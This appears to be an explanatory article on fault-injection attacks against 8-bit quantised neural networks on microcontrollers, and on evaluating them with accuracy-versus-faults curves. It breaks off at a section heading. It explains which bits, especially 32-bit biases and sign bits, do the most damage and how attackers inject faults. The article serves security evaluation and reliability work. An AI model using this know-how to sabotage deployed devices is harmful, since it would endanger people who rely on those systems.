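# Fault-injection attacks on 8-bit neural networks in embedded devices, and measuring robustness by accuracy against number of faults

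## How an 8-bit network runs on a microcontroller, and how faults reach it

In a fault-injection attack, an attacker deliberately disturbs a working chip to make it compute something wrong. The attack doesn't require a software bug. A brief dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse close to the package or a laser spot on the silicon can corrupt a bit of data or make the processor skip an instruction. In *SoK*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the security interest in such faults to a 1997 theoretical result that hardware errors could compromise encrypted systems.

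Neural networks became targets for fault injection once they moved from data centres into cheap devices that anyone can pick up and open. Such a network holds thousands or millions of learned numbers, called weights. A fault in a weight often leaves the program running and changes only its answers, so the damage is easy to miss. Evaluators, who measure a device's robustness by attacking it themselves, mostly report the damage as a curve of the network's accuracy on a set of test examples against the number of faults. How much one fault lowers the accuracy depends on how the device stores and uses its weights.

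### The chip and its memories

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, with a processor, some memory and connections for sensors and motors. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives typical clock speeds of 40 to 400 MHz, power budgets of a few milliwatts and memory that often amounts to hundreds of kilobytes. The three Arm chips used in *MicroNets* (Banbury, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) cost between 3 and 8 dollars. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026), a paper on the low end of the market, includes a far smaller chip with 16 KB of permanent storage and 512 bytes of working memory.

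That permanent storage is flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. It holds the program and, usually, the weights. The working memory is SRAM (static random-access memory), which loses its contents at power-off. It holds the activations, the intermediate values that one layer of the network passes to the next. When Banbury and colleagues put the weights in SRAM too, they gained about 1% in speed but used up space needed for the activations, which cannot be stored in flash. Some networks do read their weights from RAM, such as the small satellite-image classifiers that *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) studies on an Arm Cortex-M3, a common microcontroller core.

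### One layer, step by step

Training normally produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces each of them with a small integer and keeps one scale for the whole layer. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme, and *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) still describes it as the basis of modern 8-bit deployment. With s for the scale, it is

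r = s × (q − z)

where r is the real value, q the stored integer and z the zero point, the integer that stands for a real value of zero. The zero point is optional. For weights many tools set it to 0, and then the real value is just the scale times the integer.

A simple way to set the scale, used in *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), is to divide the largest weight in the layer by 127. A layer whose largest weight is 1.27 gets a scale of 0.01. A trained weight of 0.0523 is then 5.23 steps, which rounds to 5. The weight is stored as that integer, which takes one byte instead of four, and counts as 0.05.

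Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, print the loop that does this in NNoM, an open-source library for running networks on microcontrollers. For every neuron the processor goes through these steps:

1. Load one 8-bit input.
2. Load the matching 8-bit weight from flash.
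3. Multiply the two and add the product to a running total.
4. After the last input, shift the total right by a fixed number of binary places, clamp the result to the range −128 to 127, and write it out as the neuron's 8-bit output.

A product of two 8-bit integers can be as large as 16,384, and a neuron may add up hundreds of these products, so *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) recommends holding the running total in a wider accumulator, typically 32 bits. The shift in the last step divides the total by a power of two to bring it back to the scale of the next layer. NNoM needs only a shift because it allows only powers of two as scales. The general scheme of Jacob and colleagues multiplies by an integer before shifting.

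A bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, is usually stored as a 32-bit integer instead of an 8-bit one. Jacob and colleagues argue that the extra width protects accuracy, because one bias feeds into many outputs and a rounding error in it shifts them all in the same direction. The extra width also gives an attacker bits with much larger place values to target.

### What one wrong bit does to a weight

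Processors normally store signed integers in two's complement. In an 8-bit integer, the lowest seven bits count for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, as in ordinary binary, and the top bit counts for −128. Any number with a 1 in the top bit is therefore negative, so this bit is also the sign bit.

The integer 5 is 00000101 in this notation, and with a scale of 0.01 it represents a weight of 0.05. Flipping the sign bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, so the weight becomes −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit instead gives 4, so the weight becomes 0.04, which is unlikely to change the output noticeably.

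Some attacks can only force a bit to 1 (a bit-set), so their effect depends heavily on the starting value. For example, the integer −5 is 11111011, and a bit-set on its sign bit changes nothing because that bit is already 1. The table shows the effect at each bit position.

| Place value of the faulted bit | 5 after a bit-flip | 5 after a bit-set | −5 after a bit-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 (sign bit) | −123 | −123 | −5, no change |
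| 64 | 69 | 69 | −5, no change |
| 32 | 37 | 37 | −5, no change |
| 16 | 21 | 21 | −5, no change |
| 8 | 13 | 13 | −5, no change |
| 4 | 1 | 5, no change | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | −5, no change |
| 1 | 4 | 5, no change | −5, no change |

Seven of the eight possible bit-sets leave −5 unchanged, and the remaining one moves it by four steps. This is typical of small negative numbers, which begin with a run of 1s in two's complement. Trained weights tend to cluster around zero, so an attacker limited to bit-sets can turn a small positive weight into a large negative one but can barely change a small negative weight.

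A single flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. With a scale of 0.01, that is a change of 1.28, slightly more than the largest weight in the layer. The zero point doesn't affect the size of the change, because it cancels when the old value is subtracted from the new one. One unusually large weight increases the scale for the entire layer, so every bit-flip in that layer causes a larger change. A fault can also create a value that the device would never store by itself. Jacob and colleagues keep weights between −127 and 127, but flipping the sign bit of a stored 0 produces −128.

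Without the fault, a neuron's running total might be 6,400, which the final step divides by 128 to give an output of 50. If the weight that went from 5 to −123 is multiplied by an input of 100, the total changes by −128 × 100 = −12,800 to −6,400, and the output becomes −50. Many networks then apply ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron outputs 0. This harms the network, but the error in one neuron can't get much worse, because the clamp keeps its output within 8 bits whatever the total is.

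### Why floating-point weights are more fragile

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its magnitude is (1 + fraction) × 2^(e − 127), where e is the integer stored in the exponent bits. Flipping an exponent bit therefore multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two, whereas flipping a bit of an integer weight adds to it or subtracts from it.

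Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, give the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping the sixteenth bit of the fraction gives 0.15625828. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 1.25 × 2^125, or roughly a 5 followed by 37 zeros. Nor is the example a special case. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in size, which takes in most weights of a typical trained network, and flipping it adds 128 to the exponent. (Weights of size 1 or more fare no better: they land on the codes for infinity or "not a number".)

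Hong and colleagues then flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They called a parameter vulnerable if any single flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In their basic network, half of the parameters were vulnerable. The other half were safe largely because ReLU turns an enormous negative sum into zero. With an activation function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose to 99%.

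Quantising or binarising the weights reduced the vulnerable share from 50% to between 1 and 2%. Capping the activations also helped by itself. In AlexNet, a larger image classifier, a version of ReLU that never outputs more than 6 reduced the vulnerable share from 47% to 3%. Both limits on an 8-bit network, the bounded weight and the clamped output, therefore seem to make it less vulnerable. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, start from the same reasoning and test it with electromagnetic pulses on real memory chips, where the floating-point networks did much worse. But Hong and colleagues counted the bits that do damage when flipped one at a time, so an 8-bit network with hardly any such bits may still fail when a particular set of ten flips together.

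### How faults reach the chip

Voltage and clock glitches are the cheap ways to inject faults. Every signal on the chip has to settle between two clock ticks, before the circuit captures it. A dip in the supply voltage slows the signals down, and an early tick gives them less time, so either can make the chip capture a wrong value. Liu and colleagues treat the two methods as functionally the same, citing experiments in which both produced identical faults. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) rates both high for precision in time but low for precision in space, because they disturb the whole chip at once.

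An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil affects one region of the chip and does not require opening the package, but it is too coarse to target a single bit. A laser can do so, but the package must be opened to expose the silicon. Liu and colleagues estimate that equipment costs 50 to 600 dollars for glitching, 4,000 to more than 10,000 for electromagnetic pulses, and 500 to more than 50,000 for lasers. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a security evaluation of a processor design, also lists heating, cooling and focused ion beams as ways to inject faults.

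Radiation can also change bits in memory, as a laser does, when a charged particle passes through a memory cell. Engineers first documented this in satellites in 1975, with four upsets in 17 years of operation. Because these faults are accidental, radiation belongs to the study of reliability more than of security, but the damaged bit looks the same in both cases, and researchers in the two fields use many of the same tools.

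Much of the literature on attacking neural networks assumes Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of memory repeatedly until cells in the neighbouring rows leak their charge and lose their values. The attacker never has to touch the machine. But Rowhammer works on DRAM, the main memory of phones, laptops and servers, and a typical microcontroller has none. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) describes this class of device as having kilobytes to megabytes of SRAM and no DRAM, and Dumont and colleagues rule out Rowhammer on microcontrollers for the same reason. Abushahla and colleagues list a few larger boards with 32 or 64 MB of RAM, some of which may be DRAM, so an evaluator should check the memory type of the actual board. On the small chips, the attacks described here require the attacker to have physical possession of the device.

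### Fault models

Nobody can simulate the physics of a pulse for each of a million weights. Evaluators use a fault model instead, a rule that says what a fault does to data or instructions. Three of them cover most of the work on 8-bit networks:

- **Bit-flip:** a 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0. Most simulations assume this.
- **Bit-set:** the bit becomes 1 whatever it was before. Lasers have this effect on the flash memory of some microcontrollers.
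- **Instruction skip:** the processor fails to carry out one instruction. *DeepLaser* (2018), an early laser study of neural networks, describes skipped or altered instructions as among the most basic attacks on microcontrollers, and highly repeatable.

Instruction skips are hard to compare with the other two kinds of fault because a skip doesn't correspond to any particular number of wrong bits. If the processor skips one multiplication, the neuron loses one product, but if it skips an instruction that controls the loop, the neuron may lose most of its inputs. Each skip counts as one fault.

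A fault model should also say how long the fault lasts. A transient fault corrupts a value only while the processor reads it. The stored copy stays correct, so the attacker has to inject the fault again for the next input. A persistent fault stays in memory until something rewrites the value. The radiation-induced bit flips that Guimarães and colleagues emulate are persistent, and they accumulate in RAM until the device reloads its weights. A convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, applies the same few weights at every position in the picture. Even within a single run of the network, a persistent fault in one of those weights therefore affects every use of it, while a transient fault may affect only one.

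### The attacker's problem

An attacker who can change only a few bits wants the ones that hurt most. Dumont and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. Let W be the original weights, W′ the weights after the attack, and M(x; W′) the network's output for an input x. The loss L measures how far that output is from the correct answer y. The attacker's aim is then to

choose W′ to maximise Σ L(M(xᵢ; W′), yᵢ), subject to HD(W, W′) ≤ S

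The sum runs over a small set of test inputs. HD is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which W and W′ differ, and S is the fault budget, the most bits the attacker may change. Under a bit-set model, the attacker is further limited to changing bits that are currently 0.

Trying every combination of bits to find the best ones to flip is impractical, even for a small network. One of the networks that Dumont and colleagues tested has only 620 parameters, or 4,960 bits, but there are about 25 million billion ways to choose five of those bits. Any practical attack has to narrow the search, usually by estimating from the loss which bits look most promising.

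Such a search assumes the attacker knows every weight. Few real attackers do, but Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that a sound security evaluation has to include worst-case scenarios and advanced threats. An evaluator who underestimates what an attacker knows will report a device as safer than it is.

The number of faults attempted can exceed the number of bits changed. A bit-set fault on a bit that is already 1 changes nothing. A search may also flip the same bit twice. In one trial by Rakin and colleagues, on a 4-bit image classifier, 23 flips left only 21 bits different from the original. A published fault budget may count either attempts or changed bits, so it helps to check which.

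### The accuracy-versus-faults curve

A(k) is the accuracy on a test set after k faults. The curve starts at A(0), the clean accuracy, and at its other end is the random-guess level, the accuracy of blind guessing. That level is 10% for the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 0.1% for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A network at this level is useless as a classifier. A damaged network can be wrong more often than chance, so the level is a reference line rather than a strict floor.

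Dividing the number of faults, k, by the total number of stored bits gives the bit error rate, so five faults in 4,960 bits is a rate of 0.1%. The relative accuracy drop, which Hong and colleagues use, is the lost accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% is a drop of 0.5. A ten-class network that started at 90% and now guesses at random has a drop of about 0.89 rather than 1, because it is still right about 10% of the time.

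The same network can have very different curves depending on how the faults are chosen. An average curve plots the mean accuracy over many random draws of k faults. For a worst-case curve, a search picks the most damaging faults for each value of k. Rakin and colleagues simulated both kinds of fault on an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with about 93 million weight bits. A hundred random bit flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while 13 chosen flips lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

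Place values explain only part of that gap. Flipping a random bit in an 8-bit weight changes the weight by about 32 steps on average (the magnitudes of the eight place values sum to 255, divided by 8), while flipping the sign bit changes it by 128. Always flipping the sign bit therefore makes the average change about four times as large. The rest of the gap must come from choosing the right weights and choosing them in combination.

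The average curve is the natural measure for radiation and other accidental faults, but it can greatly overstate the robustness of a device whose attacker chooses where to inject faults. The worst-case curve can also overstate robustness, because it shows only the lowest accuracy the search found, and the true minimum may be lower.

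## Simulated random faults: how accuracy falls when nobody aims

An average curve is the cheapest kind to produce, because it needs neither a laser nor a search for the worst bits. The evaluator loads the quantised network into an ordinary machine-learning library and repeats a short routine:

1. Choose a number of faults, k.
2. Draw k different bits from all the stored bits, giving every bit the same chance.
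3. Flip those bits and run the whole test set.
4. Record the accuracy, restore the original weights and draw again.

The mean of the recorded accuracies is A(k), one point on the curve. The evaluator then moves on to a larger k.

The individual results are worth keeping as well as the mean. A mean of 80% could come from draws that all land close to 80%, or from a much more worrying device whose network stays at 90% in seven draws out of eight and drops to 10% in the eighth.

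### A number of faults or a rate of faults

Some studies fix the number of faults and others fix the bit error rate. The 8-bit ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues attacked has 93,516,096 weight bits, so 100 flips correspond to a rate of about 1.07 in a million. When the rate is fixed, each bit flips independently with that probability, so the number of flips varies between simulation runs. At a rate of one in a million, this network gets 93.5 flips on average, and about two runs in three have between 84 and 103.

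The choice between a fixed number of flips and a fixed rate per bit matters most when networks differ in size. In the 620-parameter network described earlier, which has 4,960 bits, 100 flips would corrupt 2% of the memory, while a rate of one flip per million bits would leave it untouched in about 199 draws out of 200.

In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) tested an 8-bit network that labels every pixel of a driving scene. They compared the full model, with 31.14 million parameters, with a pruned copy that had 99% fewer parameters and almost the same accuracy. At each of 13 fault counts between 1 and 2,000, they ran 150 trials of random bit flips and measured how many pixels changed label. The pruned copy did much worse. But 1,000 flips affect about four bits in a million in the large model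 and four in ten thousand in the small one. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues point out that the large model would collect roughly a hundred times as many flips under the same radiation. Comparing the models at equal fault counts is therefore unfair to the small one if the faults come from radiation.

For an attacker who has to inject each fault separately, the count is the more natural measure.

### An early result: 100 flips, almost no damage

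In 2019, Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, mainly to show why an attacker would need to search for which bits to flip. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. In the floating-point version, flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to ruin the network. They concluded that random flipping is not a practical attack on quantised weights.

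The experiment corrupts about one bit in a million, so it covers only the flat start of the average accuracy curve. It doesn't show how many random flips the network can take before its accuracy collapses.

### A full curve, and training to improve it

In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) increased the number of faults in two networks until accuracy reached its lowest level. The first, which they call CCDF, is a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The second is MobileNetV2, a larger network designed for mobile devices, trained on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes.

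Vinck and colleagues' simulator can inject faults into each layer's 8-bit inputs, weights and outputs, and its 32-bit biases and accumulators. Before each forward pass (one run of the network), it picks a set number of bits at random from the whole network, then flips each one when the computation reaches it. The faults are therefore transient, and many hit values that exist only briefly. Vinck and colleagues calculate the fault rate by dividing the number of faults by the number of vulnerable bits in one forward pass. That total is larger than the number of stored weight bits, so their rates can't be compared directly with a bit error rate for weights alone.

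The researchers gradually raised the number of faults per inference, ran the entire test set at each fault count, and did the experiment three times to get a 95% confidence interval. In both networks, accuracy fell as the number of faults increased, then levelled off at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

A second experiment injected faults into one kind of value at a time. The order of sensitivity differed between the two networks, but in both, the 32-bit biases and accumulators were more sensitive than the 8-bit values at the same fault rate. Vinck and colleagues explain that the 32-bit values are usually far smaller than the format allows, so flipping a high bit produces an error much larger than the original value. Flipping the bit worth 2^30 changes a running total by 65,536 times the largest possible product of two 8-bit values. The final clamp limits the neuron's output, but by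 then the error is far larger than the value the neuron had computed.

Fault-aware training injects random faults during training so that the network learns weights that tolerate them. (Random bit error training is similar, but fixes the rate of faults instead of the number.) Without faults, networks trained this way were as accurate as the originals. With a reduction in accuracy of up to 1% allowed, the digit classifier withstood over 50% more faults than before, and MobileNetV2 withstood three times as many.

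Two details of the set-up limit these gains:

- Faults in the 32-bit values made training unstable, so Vinck and colleagues switched them off and assumed that the hardware protects those values. The gains therefore apply to a device that already protects its most sensitive parts.
- They used the same number of faults in training as in testing. Each point on the improved curve thus seems to belong to a network prepared for exactly that number of faults, whereas a real device has one set of weights and has to cope with whatever number arrives.

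The simulation also leaves out faults in the control circuits and particle strikes that flip several bits at once. Leaving out multi-bit strikes could matter quite a lot. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) models strikes on 8-bit weights as bursts of neighbouring bits, where 33% of strikes flip more than one bit and the average strike flips 2.65. At that average, 100 strikes would flip about 265 bits.

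### How many injections are enough

Testing every possible fault is rarely feasible. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) reports doing so for ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier with floating-point weights. It took 17,174,144 injections and about 37 days. Most evaluators instead test a random sample and use a formula to choose its size. The formula usually comes from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper on integrated circuits.

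The formula applies to experiments with a yes-or-no outcome: the evaluator injects one fault and checks whether it causes a failure, such as a wrong prediction. If a share p of all faults cause failures, the share measured in a sample of n faults typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying this by a constant t gives the margin of error, e. The constant is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Solving for n, and correcting for the fact that the number of possible faults N is finite, gives

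n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Nobody knows p beforehand, so evaluators usually set it to 0.5, the value that demands the largest sample.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues used the formula for a separate campaign of single flips, with a margin of 2.5% and 95% confidence. The calculation goes as follows:

- t² × p × (1 − p) = 1.96² × 0.25 = 0.9604
- e² = 0.025² = 0.000625
- 0.9604 / 0.000625 = 1,536.64

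For a very large layer, n therefore approaches 1,537. A layer with 9,216 8-bit weights has N = 73,728 possible flips, and the full formula gives 1,506. Layer size hardly matters, just as an opinion poll doesn't need many more respondents in a large country than in a small one. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues rounded up to 1,550 injections per layer, or 155,000 in total. Halving the margin of error would have required about four times as many injections.

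A point on an accuracy curve needs a slightly different margin-of-error calculation, because each draw gives an accuracy rather than a yes or no. If the accuracies from m draws have standard deviation s, the margin on their mean is t × s / √m. With 150 draws and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin is about 1.6 points at 95% confidence.

### Why the formula misses the worst bits

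Both margins describe the error in an average. The sampling formula assumes that every injection has the same probability of causing a failure. Ruospo and colleagues argue that this assumption is acceptable if the evaluator treats the network as a black box and only wants its overall failure rate. The assumption fails if the evaluator uses the same sample to look for the weakest layer or bit, because layers and bits differ in vulnerability. For ResNet-20, the formula gave a sample of 16,625 injections across the whole network, and only 27 of them fell in the first layer. The target margin was 1%, but the average margin for individual layers was 1.57%.

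Rare failures are harder to measure. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give the example of a measured failure rate of 0.16% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*. The true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%, a range too wide to be useful in a safety case.

A network can pass a random-fault test and still have many dangerous bits. Suppose an evaluator flips 1,537 random bits of the 8-bit ResNet-18, one at a time, and none causes a failure. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be nearly 0.2%, or more than 180,000 of the network's 93.5 million bits. If only 100 bits were dangerous, the sample would have about a 0.16% chance of including any of them. Testing single flips also misses the effects of combinations, such as the 13 chosen flips that ruined this network.

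Smarter sampling requires fewer injections but has the same limitation. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) groups a network's values into ranges in which a given bit-flip does similar damage, and concentrates the injections on the ranges that most affect the estimate. This reduced the number of injections by a factor of up to 72, but the method still estimates a failure rate. It also works on 32-bit floating-point numbers, where the effect of a flip depends strongly on the value it hits. In an 8-bit integer, flipping a given bit always changes the value by the same amount, so grouping values by range would probably help less.

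### What simulating the hardware adds

The simulations above inject faults at the software level, changing numbers in the network without modelling the chip that computes them. A hardware-level simulation also models the circuit, down to its registers or even its individual logic gates, and injects the fault there. It can show a much larger or much smaller drop in accuracy than a software-level simulation.

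Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, compared software-level and hardware-level fault injection on ten 8-bit image classifiers. The hardware was a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. The researchers counted a fault as critical if it changed the network's top answer. On average, 2.98% of software-level faults were critical, compared with 0.55% of hardware-level faults. For ResNet-18 the figures were 1.76% and 0.64%. The hardware-level share is lower partly because many faults in the circuit don't affect its output. For example, a corrupted weight does no harm while the unit multiplies it by zero. However, one flipped register can corrupt several outputs, which a software-level flip of a single output value doesn't reproduce.

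Software-level results can also be far too optimistic about permanent hardware faults. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) studied such faults in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*. They simulated the multiplier of a small low-power processor gate by gate, with one wire permanently fixed at 0 or 1. To save time, they computed the faulty multiplier's answer for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers and looked up the network's products in a table of these answers. They tested 1,174 such faults one at a time, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of 72.7 percentage points. MobileNet's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 17.9%.

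One broken wire in the multiplier can do more damage than 100 random weight flips because the multiplier takes part in every multiplication in the convolutional layers, while a flipped weight affects only the sums that use it. Each broken wire still counts as one fault, so the number of faults means little unless the evaluator defines a fault. The average is also misleading here because most of the faults either barely reduced accuracy or reduced it to chance, and few had an effect in between.

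Hardware can also fail in ways that a software-level simulation can't show. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a review of 139 papers which found that software-level injection misses certain failures in the flow of execution. Guimarães and colleagues saw crashes when they ran their networks on a real Cortex-M3 board and used a debugger to flip weight bits in its memory. They added one random flip at a time until an answer changed, then reloaded the weights and started again. Most of the changed answers came from low-order bits, which is surprising given their small place values. Sign-bit flips tended to crash the program instead. Guimarães and colleagues don't explain how a wrong weight could cause a crash, so it is worth checking whether the effect is specific to their software.

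Simulating in this much detail is slow. With an 8 × 8 grid, Tonetto and colleagues needed 76 minutes to simulate one layer of ResNet-50 on the complete chip. They therefore simulated only the grid, and only for the piece of the calculation that contains the fault. Their injection campaigns then took 6% longer on average than software-level ones.

### Reliability against chance, security against an attacker

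An average curve is the right tool for predicting how a device copes with accidental faults, provided that the simulated faults resemble the real ones. If radiation causes λ independent flips on average between two reloads of the weights, the number of flips k follows a Poisson distribution, and the expected accuracy just before a reload is

Σ P(k) × A(k), where P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the margin of error.) An engineer can use this to decide how often the device should reload its weights, or whether it needs protected memory.

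The curve of accuracy against number of random faults can't show that a device is secure. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues chose random faults partly because they considered targeted attacks on embedded systems very improbable. That may be reasonable for a car exposed to cosmic rays, but it is an assumption about attackers that simulating random faults can't test.

By trying repeatedly, an attacker who can't aim may still do more damage than the average curve suggests. The network that stays at 90% in seven draws out of eight and drops to 10% in the eighth has an average accuracy of 80%, but an attacker who can reset the device and make ten independent attempts has a 74% chance of reducing it to random guessing at least once.

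## Faults injected into one part of the network at a time

To find out where a network is fragile, an evaluator can restrict the faults to one part of it. The routine is the same as for random faults anywhere, except that the evaluator draws the bits from one layer, one bit position or one tensor (an array of numbers, such as all the biases of a layer) and leaves the rest alone. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, a scheme for protecting weights, score each layer this way:

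S = A(0) − E[A(flips in this layer only)]

Here E is the average over many random draws. A high score means a fragile layer.

The average for the whole network is a mixture of the averages for its parts. If part i holds a share fᵢ of the bits, and one random flip in it costs Dᵢ points of accuracy on average, then one random flip anywhere costs

D = Σ fᵢ × Dᵢ

Suppose one part of the network holds 0.2% of the bits, and each bit flip there lowers accuracy by 75 percentage points, while flips elsewhere have no effect. A random flip then lowers accuracy by 0.15 points on average, so the network looks very robust. Even 64 random flips would miss the fragile part in 88% of draws.

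### Biases are far more fragile than weights

Those numbers are close to a real case. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues tested six 8-bit networks, five for images and one for speech. They flipped one random bit in one tensor, measured how far the network's raw class scores moved, squared the change and averaged it over 200 trials. Depending on the network, the average squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median weight tensor. Squaring exaggerates the gap, which is a factor of about 8 to 110 after taking the square root.

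The effect on accuracy was just as uneven. ResNet18 starts at 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One random bit flip in a high-precision tensor, one of the few that stay wider than 8 bits, lowered that by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in an 8-bit tensor lowered it by a median of 0 points. The high-precision flips changed more than half of the network's intermediate values by over 10%, and the 8-bit flips changed about 1% of them by that much.

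The 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in these six networks, so a random flip rarely lands anywhere else. (A median of 0 doesn't make the weights safe, either. A few weight flips do serious damage, but an attacker has to search for them.)

### What clipping does to a wrong bias

A bias has the same scale as the running total it joins, which is the input scale times the weight scale. With an input scale of 0.02 and a weight scale of 0.01, the bias scale is 0.0002. Bit 30 of a 32-bit bias counts for 2^30, or 1,073,741,824 steps, so flipping it shifts the real value by

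1,073,741,824 × 0.0002 ≈ 215,000

One flip can change an 8-bit weight in the same layer by at most 1.28. The size of the shift doesn't depend on the value of the bias, so an attacker can cause it without knowing any of the parameters.

The neuron can't output 215,000, because the last step of the layer clips the result to 8 bits. If the output scale is 0.05, one output step equals 250 steps of the running total, so the flip moves the result about 4.3 million output steps from its correct value. Clipping then limits it to 127 or −128. A small positive bias has a 0 in bit 30, so the flip adds to it and the output sticks at 127. A small negative bias has a 1 there, so the flip subtracts from it and the output sticks at −128, which ReLU turns into zero.

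Clipping therefore limits the size of the error at each output, but not the number of outputs affected. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position in every image, so the whole channel (the grid of outputs from one filter) becomes constant and carries no information. If it sticks at 127, the next layer receives the largest possible value at every position. Abumandour and colleagues found that a defence based on clipping activations didn't change their attack's success rate, because 8-bit inference already clips activations to nearly the same limits.

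Clipping also makes flips in many bits about equally harmful. In this example, flipping bit 16 of the bias changes the running total by 65,536 steps, or 262 output steps, which is more than the full 8-bit range. A flip anywhere in the upper half of the bias, from bit 16 upwards, will therefore normally push the output to one end of its range. Flipping bit 13 moves the output by 33 steps, and flipping bit 9 moves it by only 2. The positions depend on the scales, but Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measured a very similar pattern in their road-scene network. Flips above bit 16 of a bias caused significant errors, flips below bit 13 caused very few, and flips below bit 9 caused none.

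### The same weakness in models for small devices

Three of the six networks, ResNet8, DS-CNN and MobileNetV1, are small-device models from MLPerf Tiny, a set of standard tests for machine learning on small hardware. Their weakness was already visible in an earlier thesis, *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024), which maps the effect of flipping each bit, one at a time, in DS-CNN, MobileNetV1 and a small network that detects faulty machines by their sound. Nearly all flips did almost nothing, but in a few narrow bands, which turned out to be the high-precision tensors, a single flip could make a model worse than guessing.

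Abumandour then flipped random bits in only those tensors, repeating the attack 500 times per network. The median number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing was 7 for ResNet8, 10 for DS-CNN and 32 for MobileNetV1. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a much larger network, never fell to that level within a practical number of flips, although 21 flips were typically enough to lower it by a tenth.

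The 2026 study reports lower counts. In simulation, its median successful run needed between 2 and 4 flips on four networks, including ResNet8 and DS-CNN. Part of the difference may come from the counting method, since the newer median excludes failed runs. The target is also slightly easier to reach, because Abumandour and colleagues define guessing as always naming the most common class in their test sample, which gives 11.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 10%.

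They also carried out the attack physically, on a server with DRAM. The table gives the results for the three small-device models.

| Network | Task | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Random-guess level | Mean bits flipped in biases | Median accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | Sorting small photographs | 77,700 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 3.0 | 11.1% |
| DS-CNN | Recognising spoken words | 22,600 | 92.0% | 9.6% | 2.4 | 9.0% |
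| MobileNetV1 | Detecting a person in a picture | 211,000 | 85.4% | 50.0% | 5.3 | 50.2% |

This doesn't show that anyone can do the same to a microcontroller, which normally has no DRAM and keeps its biases in flash. Abumandour and colleagues leave lasers and other ways of injecting faults to future work. The finding about where faults do damage still applies, because a wrong bias has the same effect whatever caused the error.

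An attack of this kind, in which the attacker knows the network's structure but not all of its values, is called semi-black-box. The term also covers the quite different attack in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker has recovered part of the weights and flips sign bits in ordinary 8-bit weights. With 80% of MobileNetV2 recovered, 20 flips lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 9%. Abumandour and colleagues tried this attack on simulated memory in which few bits can flip. Even with 90% of the weight bits known, it reduced only ResNet8 to the accuracy of random guessing, and in at most 2% of runs. Each sign-bit flip moves one weight by 128 steps, which is small compared with the effect a bias flip can have.

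### Scales and program code

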